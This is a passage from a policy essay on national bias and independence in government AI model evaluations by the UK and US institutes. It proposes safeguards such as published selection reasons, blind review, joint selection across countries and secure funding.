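Evaluators have faced opposite accusations of national bias. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, argues that the international AI policy community has scrutinized American models and given China "a free pass". Until 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's published evaluations had covered only American systems. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from the institute.

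The former official also gives a first-hand account of a delay in the United States. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to reach a decision. Evaluators had chosen and tested the model quickly, so the problem was with publication rather than selection.

The British institute's focus on the most capable models partly explains its record, because Chinese models were behind the frontier. Lack of access explains much less, since the weights of the leading Chinese models were public. The criticism is therefore partly justified, although the institute's work on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 in July 2026 addressed some of it.

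The opposite accusation is that CAISI tests Chinese models to help American companies compete. CAISI's reports include prices and download counts, and the commerce secretary used the first report to promote American AI. Budd's letter praises CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. The Just Security article proposes using test results to support restrictions on Chinese models, and calls for direct action to "degrade" China's AI developers. Readers abroad could reasonably distrust tests that serve such a plan.

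A commercial motive doesn't make the findings false, and businesses that use Chinese models still need to know about weaknesses in those models' safeguards. The motive matters more for the choice of what to test. If CAISI is focusing on these models because their weights are public, it should publish the same tests for American open-weight models of similar ability. If it found similar weaknesses there and published them as prominently, it would be much harder to accuse it of conducting trade policy.

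### Ways to protect the choice

| Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory access | Developers refusing to cooperate | The government may still steer the choice |
| Published reasons for each selection | Unexplained favours to companies or ministers | Reasons can be vague or classified |
| Independent review of the score | Hidden bias in the inputs and weights | Reviewers need access to secret evidence |
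| Joint selection among countries | Protection of a country's own developers | Allies may share the same bias |
| Funding not tied to developers | Fear of losing a customer | The government can cut the budget |

Statutory access does the most to keep developers from being penalised for candour, because a developer can't avoid scrutiny by refusing access. If the British institute could demand access as the EU's AI Office can, a company asked by the American government to withhold a model would have to choose between that request and British law. That would strengthen the institute's position, but the two governments would still have to settle the conflict.

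Publishing the reasons for each selection is the easiest safeguard for a body to adopt on its own. For each evaluation, it could record whether it chose the model because of the score, staff judgement, a random draw, an outside report or a minister's request. It could publish most entries immediately and delay those that would reveal a vulnerability. A minister could still ask for an evaluation, but readers would know about it. Readers could also check whether the body treated similar models alike. If it had published evaluations of 12 out of 15 capable Chinese open-weight models but only 2 out of 10 equally capable American ones, it would have to explain the difference.

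Reviewers could test the score more directly by rating a sample of models from files that omit the developer's name and country. If their ratings of one country's models were consistently lower than the official ratings, the evaluators might be reacting to nationality. The test would be imperfect, because experts can sometimes recognise a model from its results. For classified benchmarks, the federally funded research centres mentioned earlier could serve as reviewers.

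Joint selection could build on the international network of institutes, through which ten governments already share evaluation methods. The Just Security article proposes standing joint assessments among close partners. Members could keep a common list that any of them could add a model to, but no member could remove a model alone. A government could then refuse to help test its own country's model, but it couldn't quietly drop the model from the other members' plans. The list would be more credible if its members didn't all belong to the same political alliance.

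Money from developers is a growing concern as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese pollution control, shows why a ban on paying for the evaluation itself may not be enough. Private firms ran the monitoring stations in cities assigned to them. Some cities then gave their firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped clearly around the time of signing. This fits the study's argument that cities used contracts to win over their monitors. A rule on evaluators' income should therefore also cover consulting, research grants and promises of later work.

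Public funding replaces dependence on developers with dependence on the government. ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Just Security article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. Even with a larger budget, the centre would be vulnerable to political pressure if officials could withdraw the money after an unwelcome report. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the budget for several years and requiring the government to give public reasons for dismissing the director.
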